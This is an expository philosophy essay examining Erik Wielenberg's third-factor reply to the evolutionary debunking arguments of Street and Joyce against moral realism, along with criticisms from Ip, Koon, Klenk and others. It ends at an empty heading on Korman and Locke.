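# Erik Wielenberg's third-factor reply to evolutionary debunking of moral realism

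## What is the evolutionary challenge to knowledge of objective moral truth?

According to evolutionary debunking arguments, the evolutionary origin of people's moral beliefs casts doubt on whether those beliefs are knowledge, at least if moral truth is objective. The best-known versions are in Sharon Street's "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" and Richard Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality*, both published in 2006. Erik Wielenberg replied in "On the Evolutionary Debunking of Morality" (*Ethics*, 2010). He granted that evolution shaped moral belief and that moral facts played no part in the process, but argued that moral beliefs could still be reliable. How much his reply achieves depends on what exactly the challenge is.

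### Moral realism

Evolutionary debunking arguments target moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Street writes about value in general, and she defines realism as the claim that at least some evaluative facts hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. The word "all" matters because an antirealist can agree that a person's moral judgment today may be wrong, since it might not survive reflection on everything else she values. But the antirealist denies that a moral claim could be true if it conflicted with the whole body of values that people hold or would come to hold on reflection. In Street's example, Hitler's depravity depended on what he valued, since a Hitler who had valued peace would not have been depraved. But given what he did value, the realist holds that he was depraved no matter what he or anyone else thinks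 about it.

Realists disagree about what moral facts are. Naturalists identify them with natural facts, which have causes and effects. Robust realists hold that moral properties are non-natural, and Wielenberg adds that they cause nothing. Street's dilemma is meant to apply to both views, but it is harder for robust realists to answer, because a fact that causes nothing cannot have caused anyone to believe it.

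### A challenge to knowledge

Kahane (2011) explains in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that arguments like Street's and Joyce's can show at most that someone lacks justification for a belief. The belief may still be true, so these arguments do not show that there are no moral truths. If a man settles a question by flipping a coin, the coin may give him the right answer, but he is not justified in believing it because nothing connects the coin with the truth. Kahane calls this kind of process "off track". Once the man learns where his belief came from, he has a defeater for it, which is information that takes away his justification but is no evidence that the belief is false.

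The evolutionary challenge is more specific than the skeptic's claim that anyone might be wrong about anything. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, imagines two people who cast doubt on your belief that the wall in front of you is green. A skeptic, who has run no tests, says that all your senses might be deceiving you, while an optometrist has test results suggesting that you are blue-green colorblind. Most people dismiss the skeptic, but nobody can dismiss the optometrist, and it would be absurd to answer her by insisting that the wall looks green. Vavova argues that debunkers should follow the optometrist's example and offer evidence that something has gone wrong with moral belief in particular. Evolutionary biology is supposed to supply that evidence.

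### Street's dilemma

Street begins with the empirical premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what human beings value. Creatures that looked after themselves and their young would have left far more descendants than creatures that took kinship as a reason to do harm. People's actual values fit this expectation rather well. Across cultures, people tend to think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favors.

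Biologists have standard explanations for the behavior behind such judgments. Hamilton's rule, the core of the theory of kin selection, states that selection favors helping a relative when

*rB > C*,

where *B* is the benefit to the recipient, *C* the cost to the helper (both counted in offspring) and *r* the degree of relatedness between them. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. The theory of reciprocal altruism extends the explanation to unrelated individuals who can expect repayment. Street does not suppose that genes fix finished moral judgments. She thinks that selection worked on cruder tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's experience of a threat to its offspring as calling for a response, and that these tendencies later steered reflective judgment. Had humans evolved more like lions, she suggests, men might often feel that the situation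 called for killing another male's offspring, and considered human morality would look different too.

The realist must now explain how these selective pressures relate to the independent moral truths. If they are unrelated, Street writes, forming values under the influence of evolution is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by a fluke. Street argues that rational reflection would not solve the problem, because people reflect on their values by testing some against others, and if their values as a whole are unreliable, so are the corrections. A realist who denies any relation must therefore conclude that most of our value judgments are probably wrong.

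Street argues that a match between our values and objective moral truth would be a fluke, partly because ours is only one of a great many logically possible sets of values. Vavova objects that this point has nothing to do with evolution and would count equally against every other kind of belief, since there are countless coherent systems of those too. The objection seems right, so Street's dilemma has to depend on how selection affected moral belief, and the number of alternatives does not strengthen it.

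Suppose instead that there is a relation between the moral truths and the evolutionary pressures that shaped our moral judgments. The obvious proposal is that selection favored ancestors who could grasp moral truths, much as it favored cheetahs that could run fast. Street calls this the tracking account and points out that, as a scientific hypothesis, it must compete with others. She calls its rival the adaptive link account. On this account, judging that one ought to return favors helped our ancestors survive and reproduce because it led them to return favors, and this benefit didn't depend on whether the judgment was true.

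Street thinks that the adaptive link account is clearly better than the tracking account. It doesn't need to posit independent moral truths, as the tracking account does. It also explains much more clearly how the advantage came about. A fire can burn a creature that fails to notice it, but it is hard to see what harm comes to a creature that fails to notice an irreducible moral truth. The adaptive link account also explains more. Human beings have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Shared genes and likely repayment would explain that tendency, whereas few people now want to explain it by saying that our ancestors had discovered a truth about outsiders. Nor can the tracking account explain why nobody makes certain judgments, such as Street's example that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it, since it can add only that they are false.

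So a realist must accept either wholesale error or bad science. Street rejects realism instead. If moral truth ultimately depends on what people value, she argues, it is no mystery that their values roughly match it. But her reasoning is open to question where she asserts that a realist who claims any relation between selection and moral truth must claim that selection tracked the truth. She considers no other kind of relation, and Wielenberg and other realists have tried to escape the dilemma by proposing one.

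### Joyce's pill

Whereas Street's argument concerns the content of people's values, Joyce's concerns the capacity to think in moral terms. He supposes that natural selection gave our ancestors a moral sense because cooperation benefited them in the long run but they faced immediate temptations not to cooperate. A person who believes that she *must* cooperate is more likely to do so when she is tired or sees a quick gain than a person who merely wants to. This explanation of the moral sense does not refer to any moral truths.

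To show why that should worry anyone, Joyce tells a story that Sinclair quotes at length in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. In the story, one pill makes you believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and another makes you believe that he won. You have always believed that he lost, and now you discover that somebody once slipped you the first pill. Your belief is true, and the discovery does not count against its truth, but Joyce thinks that the discovery should put the belief "on the dubious list", presumably until you can find some evidence about the battle.

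The comparison is imperfect, since evolution did not install ready-made moral beliefs one at a time. Joyce therefore adds a second case, in which the pill makes you form beliefs about Napoleon in general and your surroundings determine, at random, which ones. Those beliefs look no better. But the randomness matters to the argument. Sinclair observes that an inherited capacity for moral thought does not by itself explain any particular moral belief. Debunkers therefore have to assume that whatever else contributed to the belief, such as upbringing or argument, was equally unconnected with moral truth.

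Joyce and Street draw opposite conclusions from much the same reasoning. Joyce believes, on independent grounds, that moral claims are meant to describe objective requirements, so he cannot avoid skepticism by reinterpreting morality. He therefore accepts that we have no grounds for either maintaining or rejecting our moral beliefs. According to Kahane, Joyce would still have people use moral language as a useful fiction. Street finds general skepticism about value too implausible to accept, so she gives up realism instead. A realist who wants to defend moral knowledge against both must reject their shared claim that our moral beliefs were formed without any regard to the truth.

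The philosopher Michael Ruse, quoted in *Michael Ruse's Argument against Moral Realism and for Error Theory* (2014), imagines two worlds that are identical except that only one contains an objective morality. He says that people in both would think and act in exactly the same ways, and concludes that objective morality is redundant.

### Why eyesight escapes

Evolution also produced human eyes, but nobody infers from this that we cannot know there is a cliff ahead. The difference is that an evolutionary explanation of eyesight has to mention the things we see. Seeing predators helped our ancestors survive only because there were predators that might eat them. Sinclair makes the same contrast using beliefs about boulders. The capacity to form them plausibly evolved in part because it tracked where boulders were, whereas on Joyce's account the moral capacity evolved purely because of the behavior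 it produced.

Usefulness alone does not discredit a belief. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout on Joyce's work, illustrates this with mathematical judgments. They presumably helped our ancestors to reproduce, but it does not follow that we would make them whether or not they were true. Joyce needs a further premise, that moral judgments would have helped our ancestors even if they had been false. The third-factor reply gives a realist a reason to reject this premise, although it sounds plausible at first.

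### Doubts about the biology

Some philosophers doubt the debunkers' biology. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* points out that attitudes to slavery and to the standing of women have changed within a few centuries, too quickly for natural selection, and that even prohibitions on harm vary greatly between societies in whom they protect and when. Against Joyce, it cites studies which suggest that people in different cultures draw the line between moral rules and mere conventions in different places, and that children often learn to draw it late. Isserow (2019), in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, also finds Street's and Joyce's histories poorly supported. She is equally unconvinced by the biologist Francisco Ayala's proposal that moral judgment is a by-product of general intelligence, and recommends suspending judgment about how morality evolved. This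 does little to help the realist, because she thinks our ignorance may itself lead to moral skepticism. Vavova sets the dispute aside and asks what would follow if some such history were true. Wielenberg's reply is best read in the same way, because it is meant to work even if the debunkers are right about the biology.

### What a realist has to explain

Vavova sets out the argument in a form that shows where there is room for an answer. It has four premises:

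1. Moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
2. Evolutionary forces have influenced our moral beliefs.
3. Those forces favor fitness, not moral truth.
4. The beliefs that enhance fitness and the moral truths come apart.

Together they are supposed to give us good reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken. But premise 4 does not follow from the other three, because a process that selects for one thing can regularly produce another if the two occur together.

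The realist must therefore explain a correlation between moral beliefs and moral facts: across a wide range of cases, people tend to believe that an act is wrong when it is wrong, and not when it isn't. Saying that we were lucky does not explain this. A realist also cannot say that our beliefs make the moral facts what they are, since that would give up realism. And a robust realist like Wielenberg cannot say that the facts caused the beliefs, because on his view moral facts don't cause anything.

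Two things can also match because a third thing explains both. Every autumn in the northern hemisphere, the air grows colder and the leaves turn. The leaves don't cool the air, and the cold is not the main reason they turn, since trees respond largely to the shortening days. Both changes happen because the Earth's tilt leans the hemisphere away from the sun, so it receives less heat and its days get shorter. Someone who knew only that the leaves were turning could therefore predict colder weather quite reliably, without relying on luck.

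In a third-factor explanation, some factor explains both why people hold certain moral beliefs and why the corresponding moral claims are true, so the beliefs match the facts even though the facts had no influence on them. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* attributes an early version to the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which the features of moral behavior that increase reproductive fitness also make it morally required. If so, Joyce was wrong to suppose that the beliefs would have been just as useful had they been false, because whatever made them useful also made them true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* summarizes a different version by the philosopher David Enoch, in which selection pushed our ancestors toward beliefs that promoted survival and reproduction, and survival and reproduction happen to be good.

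The moral cases differ from the autumn leaves in two ways. The tilt causes both of its effects, whereas a moral third factor causes the belief but has to make the moral claim true non-causally. Also, anyone can check a thermometer without looking at a tree, but there seems to be no way to check the moral facts without using moral judgment, which is why critics accuse such replies of circularity. Wielenberg's third factor is our evolved cognitive faculties, which he thinks both give us moral rights and lead us to believe we have them.

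## How does Wielenberg explain the reliability of moral beliefs?

Wielenberg gave his reply in the 2010 article and reworked it in chapter 4 of his book *Robust Ethics* (2014). Ip, a critic, gives the most detailed account of both versions in *A Defence of the Evolutionary Debunking Argument* (2020), with page references, but he fills in some of the steps himself. Cuneo quotes the book's central passage in a review of *Robust Ethics*. The reconstruction below follows these two accounts. Wielenberg also wrote "Ethics and Evolutionary Theory" (2016), which he lists as an invited article in *Analysis*. It appears to be a survey, since Ip cites it as an overview of attempts to explain morality by evolution, so the book is the best source for the argument.

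In *Can moral laws exist without God?* (2014), Wielenberg explains that he wrote the book to answer attacks on moral realism that J. L. Mackie and Gilbert Harman published in 1977. Mackie asked what "because" could mean in the claim that an act is wrong because it is deliberately cruel. Harman compared a physicist who sees a vapor trail and thinks "there goes a proton" with a passerby who sees hoodlums setting fire to a cat and thinks it is wrong. The proton causes the trail, but the wrongness doesn't seem to cause anything. Wielenberg agrees with Harman about that and also refuses to posit a special faculty for detecting moral facts, so he has to explain moral knowledge using only ordinary human mental abilities.

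### The argument in four steps

The core of the reply can be put as follows:

1. Certain cognitive faculties are enough to give a being moral rights.
2. Only a being with those faculties can believe that it has moral rights.
3. So any being that believes it has moral rights is correct.
4. Evolution explains why human beings have the faculties and why they form the belief.

Step 1 is a moral claim. Step 2 is mostly conceptual, since it concerns what it takes to have a thought about rights at all. Step 4 is empirical. Step 3 follows from the first two by logic alone. If *F* stands for having the faculties, *R* for having rights and *B* for believing that one has them, then for any being *x*:

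*Bx → Fx*, and *Fx → Rx*; therefore *Bx → Rx*.

Suppose a library admits anyone who can read, and a woman reads the notice on the door and concludes that she may enter. Her belief is true, but her right to enter did not cause it. Her ability to read gave her that right and also made the belief possible. In Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, the critic Mark Linville makes the same point in general terms, saying that having the faculties is necessary for having the belief and sufficient for having the rights.

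To think that I have a right not to be killed, I must understand what killing is and what I would lose by dying. Ip concludes that the belief requires faculties for reasoning, agency, language and social cooperation, and some grasp of death and the future. For step 1, Wielenberg relies on what he calls "wide agreement" that if there are any rights, certain cognitive faculties guarantee them. Ip suggests on his behalf that they do so because they allow people to do philosophy, make art and discover things about the world, and a being capable of that is valuable enough to deserve protection.

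Linville objects that evolution produced human reason as a means to survival, like opposable thumbs, and asks why something valuable as a means should give anyone intrinsic worth. The objection seems to confuse the cause of a faculty with its value. Selection may have favored reasoning because it helped people find food, but that doesn't mean finding food is all reasoning is good for. Still, Linville is right that nothing in the biology supports step 1, so persuading someone who doubts it would take a moral argument.

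The argument also requires the faculties in steps 1 and 2 to be the same, and they may not be. In a passage quoted by Richard Carrier, another critic, Wielenberg says that a being necessarily has rights if it can reason, suffer, experience happiness, set itself goals, and tell right from wrong and choose between them. But it isn't obvious that a being must be able to suffer in order to believe that it has rights. If a creature could reason about rights without feeling anything, it could have the belief without having every faculty on Wielenberg's list, and step 3 would no longer follow. To avoid this problem, Wielenberg would have to hold either that fewer faculties are enough for rights or that the belief requires more than it seems to. The problem makes little practical difference for human beings, since nearly all who can think about rights can also suffer.

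Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that nobody can falsely believe they have rights. Someone could still have rights without believing it, as a slave might if he has been taught from birth that he has none. For the correlation to hold in both directions, people who have the faculties must also tend to believe they have rights, and Wielenberg uses evolution to explain why they do.

### What evolution has to explain

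An evolutionary account has to explain two things. The first is why we have our cognitive faculties, which is fairly easy to explain. Language, for example, made it easier for our ancestors to cooperate, and those who could reason about their surroundings would have left more offspring.

The other is the belief that one has rights, since a creature could be clever enough to think about rights and never think that it had any. According to Ip, Wielenberg observes that people commonly believe there are things others simply ought not to do to them, such as raping or enslaving them or killing them for fun. Ip explains this belief by saying that our ancestors were fitter overall if they all believed in a right not to be killed and tried to protect one another's right. This explanation is incomplete, because an ancestor who benefited from everyone else's restraint while showing none would have done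 better still. It probably needs something like reciprocal altruism, so that those who show no restraint lose the protection of others. The benefit of believing in one's own rights is easier to see, because someone who is convinced that others must not harm her has one more reason to resist and to call on others for help.

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* classes Wielenberg with realists who answer the debunkers by proposing an alternative evolutionary hypothesis. That description fits step 4, but step 3 doesn't depend on an evolutionary hypothesis. If the evolutionary history were wrong, and people learned to believe in their rights entirely from their parents, the belief would still be true of everyone who held it, but Wielenberg would lose his explanation of why they hold it.

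### How rights can exist and cause nothing

Wielenberg answers Mackie's question about "because" with the making relation. An act's cruelty makes it wrong, and a person's ability to reason and plan likewise makes it the case that she has a right to life. The relation runs only from the non-moral feature to the moral one, so these faculties can make the right exist even though the right itself has no effects. The faculties also cause her belief that she has the right, through whatever brain processes normally produce beliefs, and the right plays no part in causing that belief.

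Wielenberg also needs this relation to explain why the moral *supervenes* on the non-moral, meaning that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way too. If it is wrong to kill one innocent baby, for example, it must also be wrong to kill another in exactly the same circumstances. Supervenience is hard for robust realists to explain, because they think that moral properties are entirely distinct from natural ones, and distinct things can usually vary independently. Wielenberg had already argued in *In Defense of Non-Natural, Non-Theistic Moral Realism* (2009) that ethical facts reduce to neither natural nor supernatural facts and require no external foundation. In the book he adds that moral properties can't vary independently of the underlying features because, in every possible world, those features *make* them present. He compares this to the way God, according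 to many theists, keeps the world in existence by willing it. Cuneo worries that the comparison may explain something obscure by something even more obscure.

Wielenberg thinks that nothing explains why the faculties have the power to make rights exist, because explanations have to end somewhere. Ip regards this as the main flaw in the reply. He argues that a theory becomes less plausible if it posits a necessary connection between distinct things and cannot explain it, and he compares the making relation to the astrologer's supposed link between zodiac signs and people's destinies. According to Cuneo, Wielenberg answers that the critics' own principle appears to involve a brute making relation of exactly the kind they object to. If positing such a relation gives us a reason to reject a theory, then one property of the theory (that it posits the relation) seems to make it have another (that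 there is reason to reject it).

The answer is clever, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Critics could hold that a reason to reject a theory consists only in its being less likely to be true. And even if everyone has to accept some brute relations, it doesn't follow that we should accept this one. But Ip's comparison with astrology is unfair, because there is no correlation between zodiac signs and destinies to explain, whereas almost everyone agrees that the moral supervenes on the non-moral. That agreement doesn't support Wielenberg's more specific claim that these faculties are enough for rights.

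### From a reliable match to knowledge

A belief can be true without being knowledge, as the coin flipper's answer shows. To explain how true moral beliefs can be knowledge, Wielenberg uses a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified, or can be knowledge, when it comes from a process that tends to yield true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works. Most people have no idea how they recognize a friend's face, but they still know who is standing in front of them. So if a person's cognitive faculties reliably produce true beliefs about rights, she can know that she has rights without having heard of a third factor.

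Wielenberg applies the same idea to moral judgment more widely. He draws on psychologists' distinction between slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking, which they call System 1. People often struggle to explain their fast moral judgments, and psychologists describe them as "dumbfounded". As Cuneo explains, some psychologists nevertheless think that these judgments follow general principles that the person cannot discover by introspection, much as a fluent speaker follows rules of grammar that she couldn't state. Wielenberg proposes that the judgments can be justified if they reliably conform to these principles.

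In Harman's example, a passerby sees hoodlums burning a cat. He sees the cat's pain and the hoodlums' amusement, and both can affect what he thinks. The cruelty leads him immediately to judge that the act is wrong. If cruelty does make acts wrong, he will tend to be right, even though the wrongness had no effect on him. Wielenberg therefore does not need to posit a faculty that detects wrongness. Cuneo finds Wielenberg's treatment of this point "suggestive but brief".

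The hidden principles might be false. A person whose fast judgments followed a principle of contempt for foreigners would apply it just as consistently. Reliabilism explains what follows if moral judgment is reliable, but it doesn't show that moral judgment is reliable. The third-factor argument is meant to show this for beliefs about rights. Reliability also depends on which process is being assessed. The faculties that lead people to believe in their own rights have also led them to many false moral beliefs, including beliefs in the inferiority of other races. Human moral thinking as a whole therefore has a mixed record at best, while the narrower process of forming beliefs about one's own rights has a perfect record, provided that step 3 is sound. Wielenberg needs the narrower description, so the result can't be extended to other moral beliefs without further argument.

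### The replies to Ruse, Street and Joyce

On Wielenberg's account, Ruse's two worlds could not differ only in whether they have an objective morality. If the people in both worlds have the same faculties, and anyone with those faculties has rights in every possible world, then the people in both worlds have rights. Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson had also claimed that people would go on thinking about right and wrong as they do even if there were no external ethical truths. A defender of Wielenberg might dismiss this as a question about an impossible situation, but Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, points out that we can often make sense of such questions. For example, if you were the number two, you would be even and not odd. So Ruse may be entitled to his claim that our beliefs would have stayed the same, and Wielenberg's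 better answer is that this does not show that our beliefs are actually unreliable.

The remaining objection is Ruse's complaint that objective morality is redundant. Wielenberg can agree that we don't need rights to explain why people believe in them. Bogardus argues that a realist needn't treat moral properties as theoretical posits. My being in pain may explain my reports of pain, but I believe in pain mainly because I feel it. A realist can likewise say that the wrongness of cruelty is apparent to us. A debunker will reply that evolution would have made cruelty seem wrong anyway, so the realist still needs the third-factor explanation to show that we can trust this appearance.

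Wielenberg can accept Street's adaptive link account. He denies only that a realist who accepts it must attribute the match between moral beliefs and moral facts to coincidence. In his explanation, selection favored certain faculties that both make rights exist and lead us to believe in them. If this explanation works, it supplies a kind of relation that Street did not consider, but only for rights. Her challenge concerns human values as a whole, and her dilemma is as strong as before for any belief that Wielenberg's explanation doesn't cover.

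Wielenberg replies to Joyce with another pill example, which Ip retells using the 2018 World Cup. The "Third Factor Pill" makes Mario believe that France won and, by backward causation, also makes France win. Neither the belief nor the victory caused the other, yet the two are bound to agree. If Mario learns that he took this pill, he has no reason to give up his belief. On this view, Joyce was wrong to assume that any belief produced without the help of the facts is dubious, because whatever produced the belief may also make it true.

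If Mario learns only that he once took a pill that causes beliefs about football, he should have doubts, because most such pills would have no effect on the tournament. He can set those doubts aside once he knows that it was a Third Factor Pill. In the moral case, the corresponding knowledge includes step 1, and debunkers will ask how Wielenberg knows it.

### Four beliefs

Wielenberg's model was designed for the belief "I have rights." Anyone who can form this belief has the necessary cognitive faculties, and anyone with those faculties has rights. It doesn't follow that people are correct about *which* rights they have. A king who believes in his divine right to rule has the faculties, but they don't give him that right. For each particular right, Wielenberg needs a version of step 1 that says the faculties are enough for that right.

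If I believe that you have rights, I must have the faculties, but you may not. I could believe the same of a river. If you do have them, then by step 1 my belief is true, so its reliability depends on how well I can tell which other beings have the faculties. That is an ordinary factual matter, and people are good at it because they can talk to one another. If they also tended to treat like cases alike, they would extend the belief from themselves to others, and Wielenberg's explanation would cover it with fairly little added. But people have often refused to treat like cases alike. Slaveholders talked to their slaves every day and could hardly have missed that the slaves could reason. Where group interest interferes in this way, the process that produces beliefs about other people's rights is much less reliable than the one that produces beliefs about our own.

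Wielenberg's model gives no support to the belief "This animal has no rights." Under Step 1, having the advanced faculties is enough for rights, but something else, such as the ability to feel pain, might be enough too. To support the belief, Wielenberg would have to add that only beings with those faculties have rights, and then newborn babies would seem to have none. Ip suggests that babies and some animals may have a different kind of right to life, based on something other than those faculties, but that suggestion counts against the belief. People who ate animals would also have found the belief convenient whether or not it was true, so the debunker's suspicion seems justified here.

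A person can't believe that promises bind without the faculties either, but having them doesn't make promises binding. One way to extend the model is through duties. In the passage that Carrier quotes, Wielenberg says that the same abilities also give a being certain obligations, and Moral Apologetics' *Sweeping Contingency Under the Rug (Part 4)* quotes him as writing that evolution has endowed us with "certain unalienable rights and duties". If only a being that can tell right from wrong could believe that it has duties, and that ability is enough to give it some, then "I have duties" is as secure as "I have rights". This doesn't yet show that promises in particular bind. A realist would have to argue that some feature of promising, perhaps that it invites another person to rely on you, makes it wrong to break a promise. She would also have to show that selection disposed people to respond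 to the same feature. Reciprocal altruism makes the evolutionary claim plausible, but the moral claim is a new premise, and believing that promises bind would no longer guarantee that they do.

So the model can be extended only one belief at a time, and each extension needs a further moral assumption. Wielenberg seems to accept this. According to Ip, he doesn't try to explain all our moral beliefs in evolutionary terms, because he thinks no such explanation is likely to be plausible.

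### Survival and pleasure as third factors

David Enoch's version, in which the third factor is the goodness of survival and reproduction, covers far more moral beliefs than Wielenberg's. Any belief that selection favored because it promoted survival and reproduction will tend to be "somewhat in line with" the moral truth. For example, the belief that pain is bad kept our ancestors away from injuries that might have killed them. Since survival is good, having a belief that protects it is also good, other things being equal. The same reasoning applies to the belief that wanton killing is wrong, and it could apply to the belief that we should keep promises, if people who keep them survive better together.

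Wielenberg's premise guarantees that a few beliefs are true, whereas Enoch's implies that many beliefs are roughly right but doesn't identify which ones. Ip objects that Enoch's explanation would also justify obviously false beliefs. Hostility to outsiders may have helped some of our ancestors survive. If helping survival is enough to align a belief with the truth, then the belief that outsiders don't matter would be roughly true. Enoch can reply that the survival of outsiders is good too. But selection favored beliefs that helped the believer and her relatives, often while harming others, and the goodness of survival in general does not make those beliefs true. Enoch needs the beliefs that selection favored to be roughly true often enough, and it is hard to say how often they are.

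Knut Skarsaune, in "Darwin and Moral Realism" (2011), starts from the assumption that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. Evolution made our ancestors enjoy things that helped them survive and reproduce, such as food and the company of their children, and people tend to think that what they enjoy is good. If pleasure usually is good, these judgments will usually be true. He argues that realists who accept the assumption can answer Street, and that those who reject it should concede that evolution has led our values astray.

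Skarsaune's assumption that pain is usually bad is probably the easiest of the three to accept, since hardly anyone who has been in pain doubts it. It also supports some beliefs that Wielenberg's model can't, such as the belief that it is bad for an animal to suffer. But it has little bearing on rights or promises. A surgeon who could save five patients by secretly killing one would prevent more suffering than she caused, yet most people think she must not do it. Skarsaune's third factor doesn't explain why they would be right, while Wielenberg's could, if cognitive faculties are enough to give the one patient a right not to be killed.

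## Does the reply use moral beliefs to which it is not entitled?

Wielenberg, Enoch and Skarsaune each start from a moral claim, and debunkers object that evolution shaped our belief in that claim along with our other moral beliefs. Wielenberg relies on wide agreement that certain cognitive faculties are enough to give a being rights. But as Moral Apologetics points out, a determined skeptic can treat this agreement as part of the illusion. When Bertrand Russell appealed to wide agreement about morality, George Santayana replied that it was little better than an "inevitable and hygienic bias". If selection disposed people to value creatures like themselves, they would agree that such creatures have rights whether or not it was true.

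### The charge of circularity

How much the charge matters depends on what Wielenberg wants his explanation to do. Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, separates the complaint that realists can't explain why moral beliefs match moral facts from the complaint that realists aren't justified in holding those beliefs. The first complaint concerns how good a theory realism is, and a realist may answer it with any principle in her theory, including the principle that certain faculties make rights exist. But a debunker who doubts that the realist is justified will ask why she believes the principle, and she can't answer by saying that it would explain the match if it were true.

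Wielenberg answered the charge in the 2010 article and again in the 2016 survey. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, cite the 2016 answer as an appeal to default entitlement. On this view, a person may trust a source of belief without independent evidence that it is reliable, as long as she has no reason to distrust it.

Although Korman and Locke think Wielenberg's reply fails, they agree with him that it isn't objectionably circular. It does use a claim that the debunker disputes. But if nobody could use disputed claims as evidence, one conversation with a person who doubted everything would leave us with no justified beliefs. Wielenberg also trusts his moral faculties without independent evidence that they work. Everyone has to trust some faculty this way. I can check my eyesight by touch and my memory by asking a friend, but I eventually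 run out of faculties to check with. Finally, he argues from moral beliefs to the reliability of moral beliefs. Biologists do something similar when they rely on things they have seen to explain why human vision is accurate.

Some philosophers make the same charge against the debunkers. *Three Problems for the Evolutionary Debunking Argument* holds that debunkers must assume or separately establish the conclusion they want. Morton (2019) looks for a less sweeping version of the charge against realists. He argues that many realists beg the question when they rely on moral claims but that naturalists do not, and that his account does not extend the charge to perception or induction. If he is right, Wielenberg, who is not a naturalist, probably begs the question.

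### Koon's independence requirement

Default entitlement to a belief lasts only until there is a reason to doubt it. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, argues that evolution gives us such a reason for moral beliefs, and that we can't then use moral beliefs to remove it. In his example, a colleague tells Alex that she has spiked his coffee with a drug that makes half the people who take it hallucinate geese. On his way home, Alex sees three geese in a field. He reasons that he can't be hallucinating, because if he were, there would be no geese there, and he can see that there are. This is a bad argument even if the drug hasn't made Alex hallucinate.

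The colleague gave him higher-order evidence, which bears on how well he is judging and not directly on whether there are geese. Under Koon's independence requirement, a person who gets such evidence about one of her ways of forming beliefs must set aside the beliefs she formed that way and assess the method by other means. The requirement doesn't lead to general skepticism, because it applies only when there is independent evidence that something has gone wrong. We have no such evidence about our eyes, which selection favored for their accuracy.

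Koon thinks we have reason to doubt our moral sense. Organs and tools suited to one task are seldom good at an unrelated one; the heart, for example, pumps blood but can't do arithmetic. So a moral sense that evolved to promote cooperation probably doesn't detect objective moral truths, unless morality has something to do with cooperation. We believe it does only because our moral sense inclines us to. Koon rejects third-factor explanations, including Wielenberg's, because they rely on our moral sense in the same way. If we set our moral intuitions aside, he argues, we have no more reason to think that goodness depends on well-being than on misery.

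Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, argues that a ban on moral assumptions would also undermine the debunker's argument. The debunker must claim that the true moral beliefs differ from the adaptive ones, and nobody can claim that without some idea of what morality requires. If moral assumptions are allowed, realists can use them to find and correct their mistakes.

Koon answers an earlier version of this dilemma with another example. A physicist hands Pete a black box and tells him that it detects morphic resonance fields, which Pete has never heard of. Pete then learns from the manufacturer that the box is a defective metronome. He should stop trusting it, even though he still doesn't know what a morphic resonance field is. That seems right, but Pete trusted the box only because of what the physicist told him, and the manufacturer has now given him a reason to disregard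 it. Vavova can say that Pete has lost his reason for thinking the box works, not that he has gained evidence that it doesn't. Koon would reply that very few metronomes detect anything, so Pete also has evidence that the box doesn't work. This reply works for tasks chosen at random, but without moral assumptions we can't tell whether knowing right from wrong is such a task for a faculty that evolved to promote cooperation.

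Koon admits that the independence requirement is the least secure part of his argument. Thomas Kelly's rival view has no such requirement and lets a person weigh all her evidence together. But another of Koon's examples is hard to dismiss, in which aliens feel obliged to keep out of certain "forbidden zones" and can say only that the zones are forbidden. Visiting scientists work out that the zones were once radioactive, and that selection favored ancestors who stayed away because radiation altered their genes. Koon thinks the aliens should now give up the belief that they must keep out.

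Suppose that one of them offers a third-factor explanation instead. She says that past radioactivity *makes* a place forbidden and also led us to believe that such places are forbidden, so our beliefs are reliable. Her explanation has the same form as Wielenberg's, and she may find its moral premise just as obvious as he finds his. It would convince no one who didn't already share her feelings about the zones. A realist needs to explain why he is more entitled to his premise than she is to hers, and he can't do that by appealing to the form of his explanation.

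### Can the doubt be deflected?

*Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* (Klenk 2017) sets out and criticizes Andrew Moon's suggestion that beliefs produced by a faculty might legitimately protect that faculty from doubt. Suppose that a pill called XX ruins the thinking of 95% of the people who take it. Normally, anyone who has taken it should distrust her own thinking, including any thought that reassures her. But suppose a trustworthy scientist tells someone beforehand that she is one of the 5% who are immune. Moon thinks that she can then take the pill and keep trusting her thinking. Her belief that she is immune is a "defeater-deflector", since it prevents the doubt from arising, even though she needs her own mind to hold it. Moon says he doesn't know whether realists have anything comparable.

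Klenk argues that they don't. He is unsure that the deflector works even for the pill. Anton is immune and Bert isn't, but both vividly remember the scientist's assurance, and Bert's memory is false. Neither can tell by introspection which of them he is. So Anton may rely on his memory only if his immunity is enough, whether or not he can recognize it. Wielenberg might accept this, since reliabilists already hold that people can know things without knowing how reliable they are.

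The moral case has no counterpart to the scientist, however, because no group of people escaped the influence of evolution and nobody formed moral beliefs before it began. Klenk allows that the doubt could be answered with evidence that doesn't depend on the ability in question. If a pill damages only color vision, a person can still rely on her memory of being told that she is immune to it. So a realist needs evidence for the reliability of moral thinking that doesn't come from moral thinking. Klenk doubts that evolutionary biology can provide it, since moral beliefs could be adaptive without being true.

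This weakens Wielenberg's own pill example. Mario learned what the Third Factor Pill does from something other than the pill, whereas step 1 of Wielenberg's argument is a product of moral thinking. However, Klenk assumes from the start that evolution gives realists a reason for doubt unless they can deflect it, which Vavova would reject.

### Korman and Locke's objection

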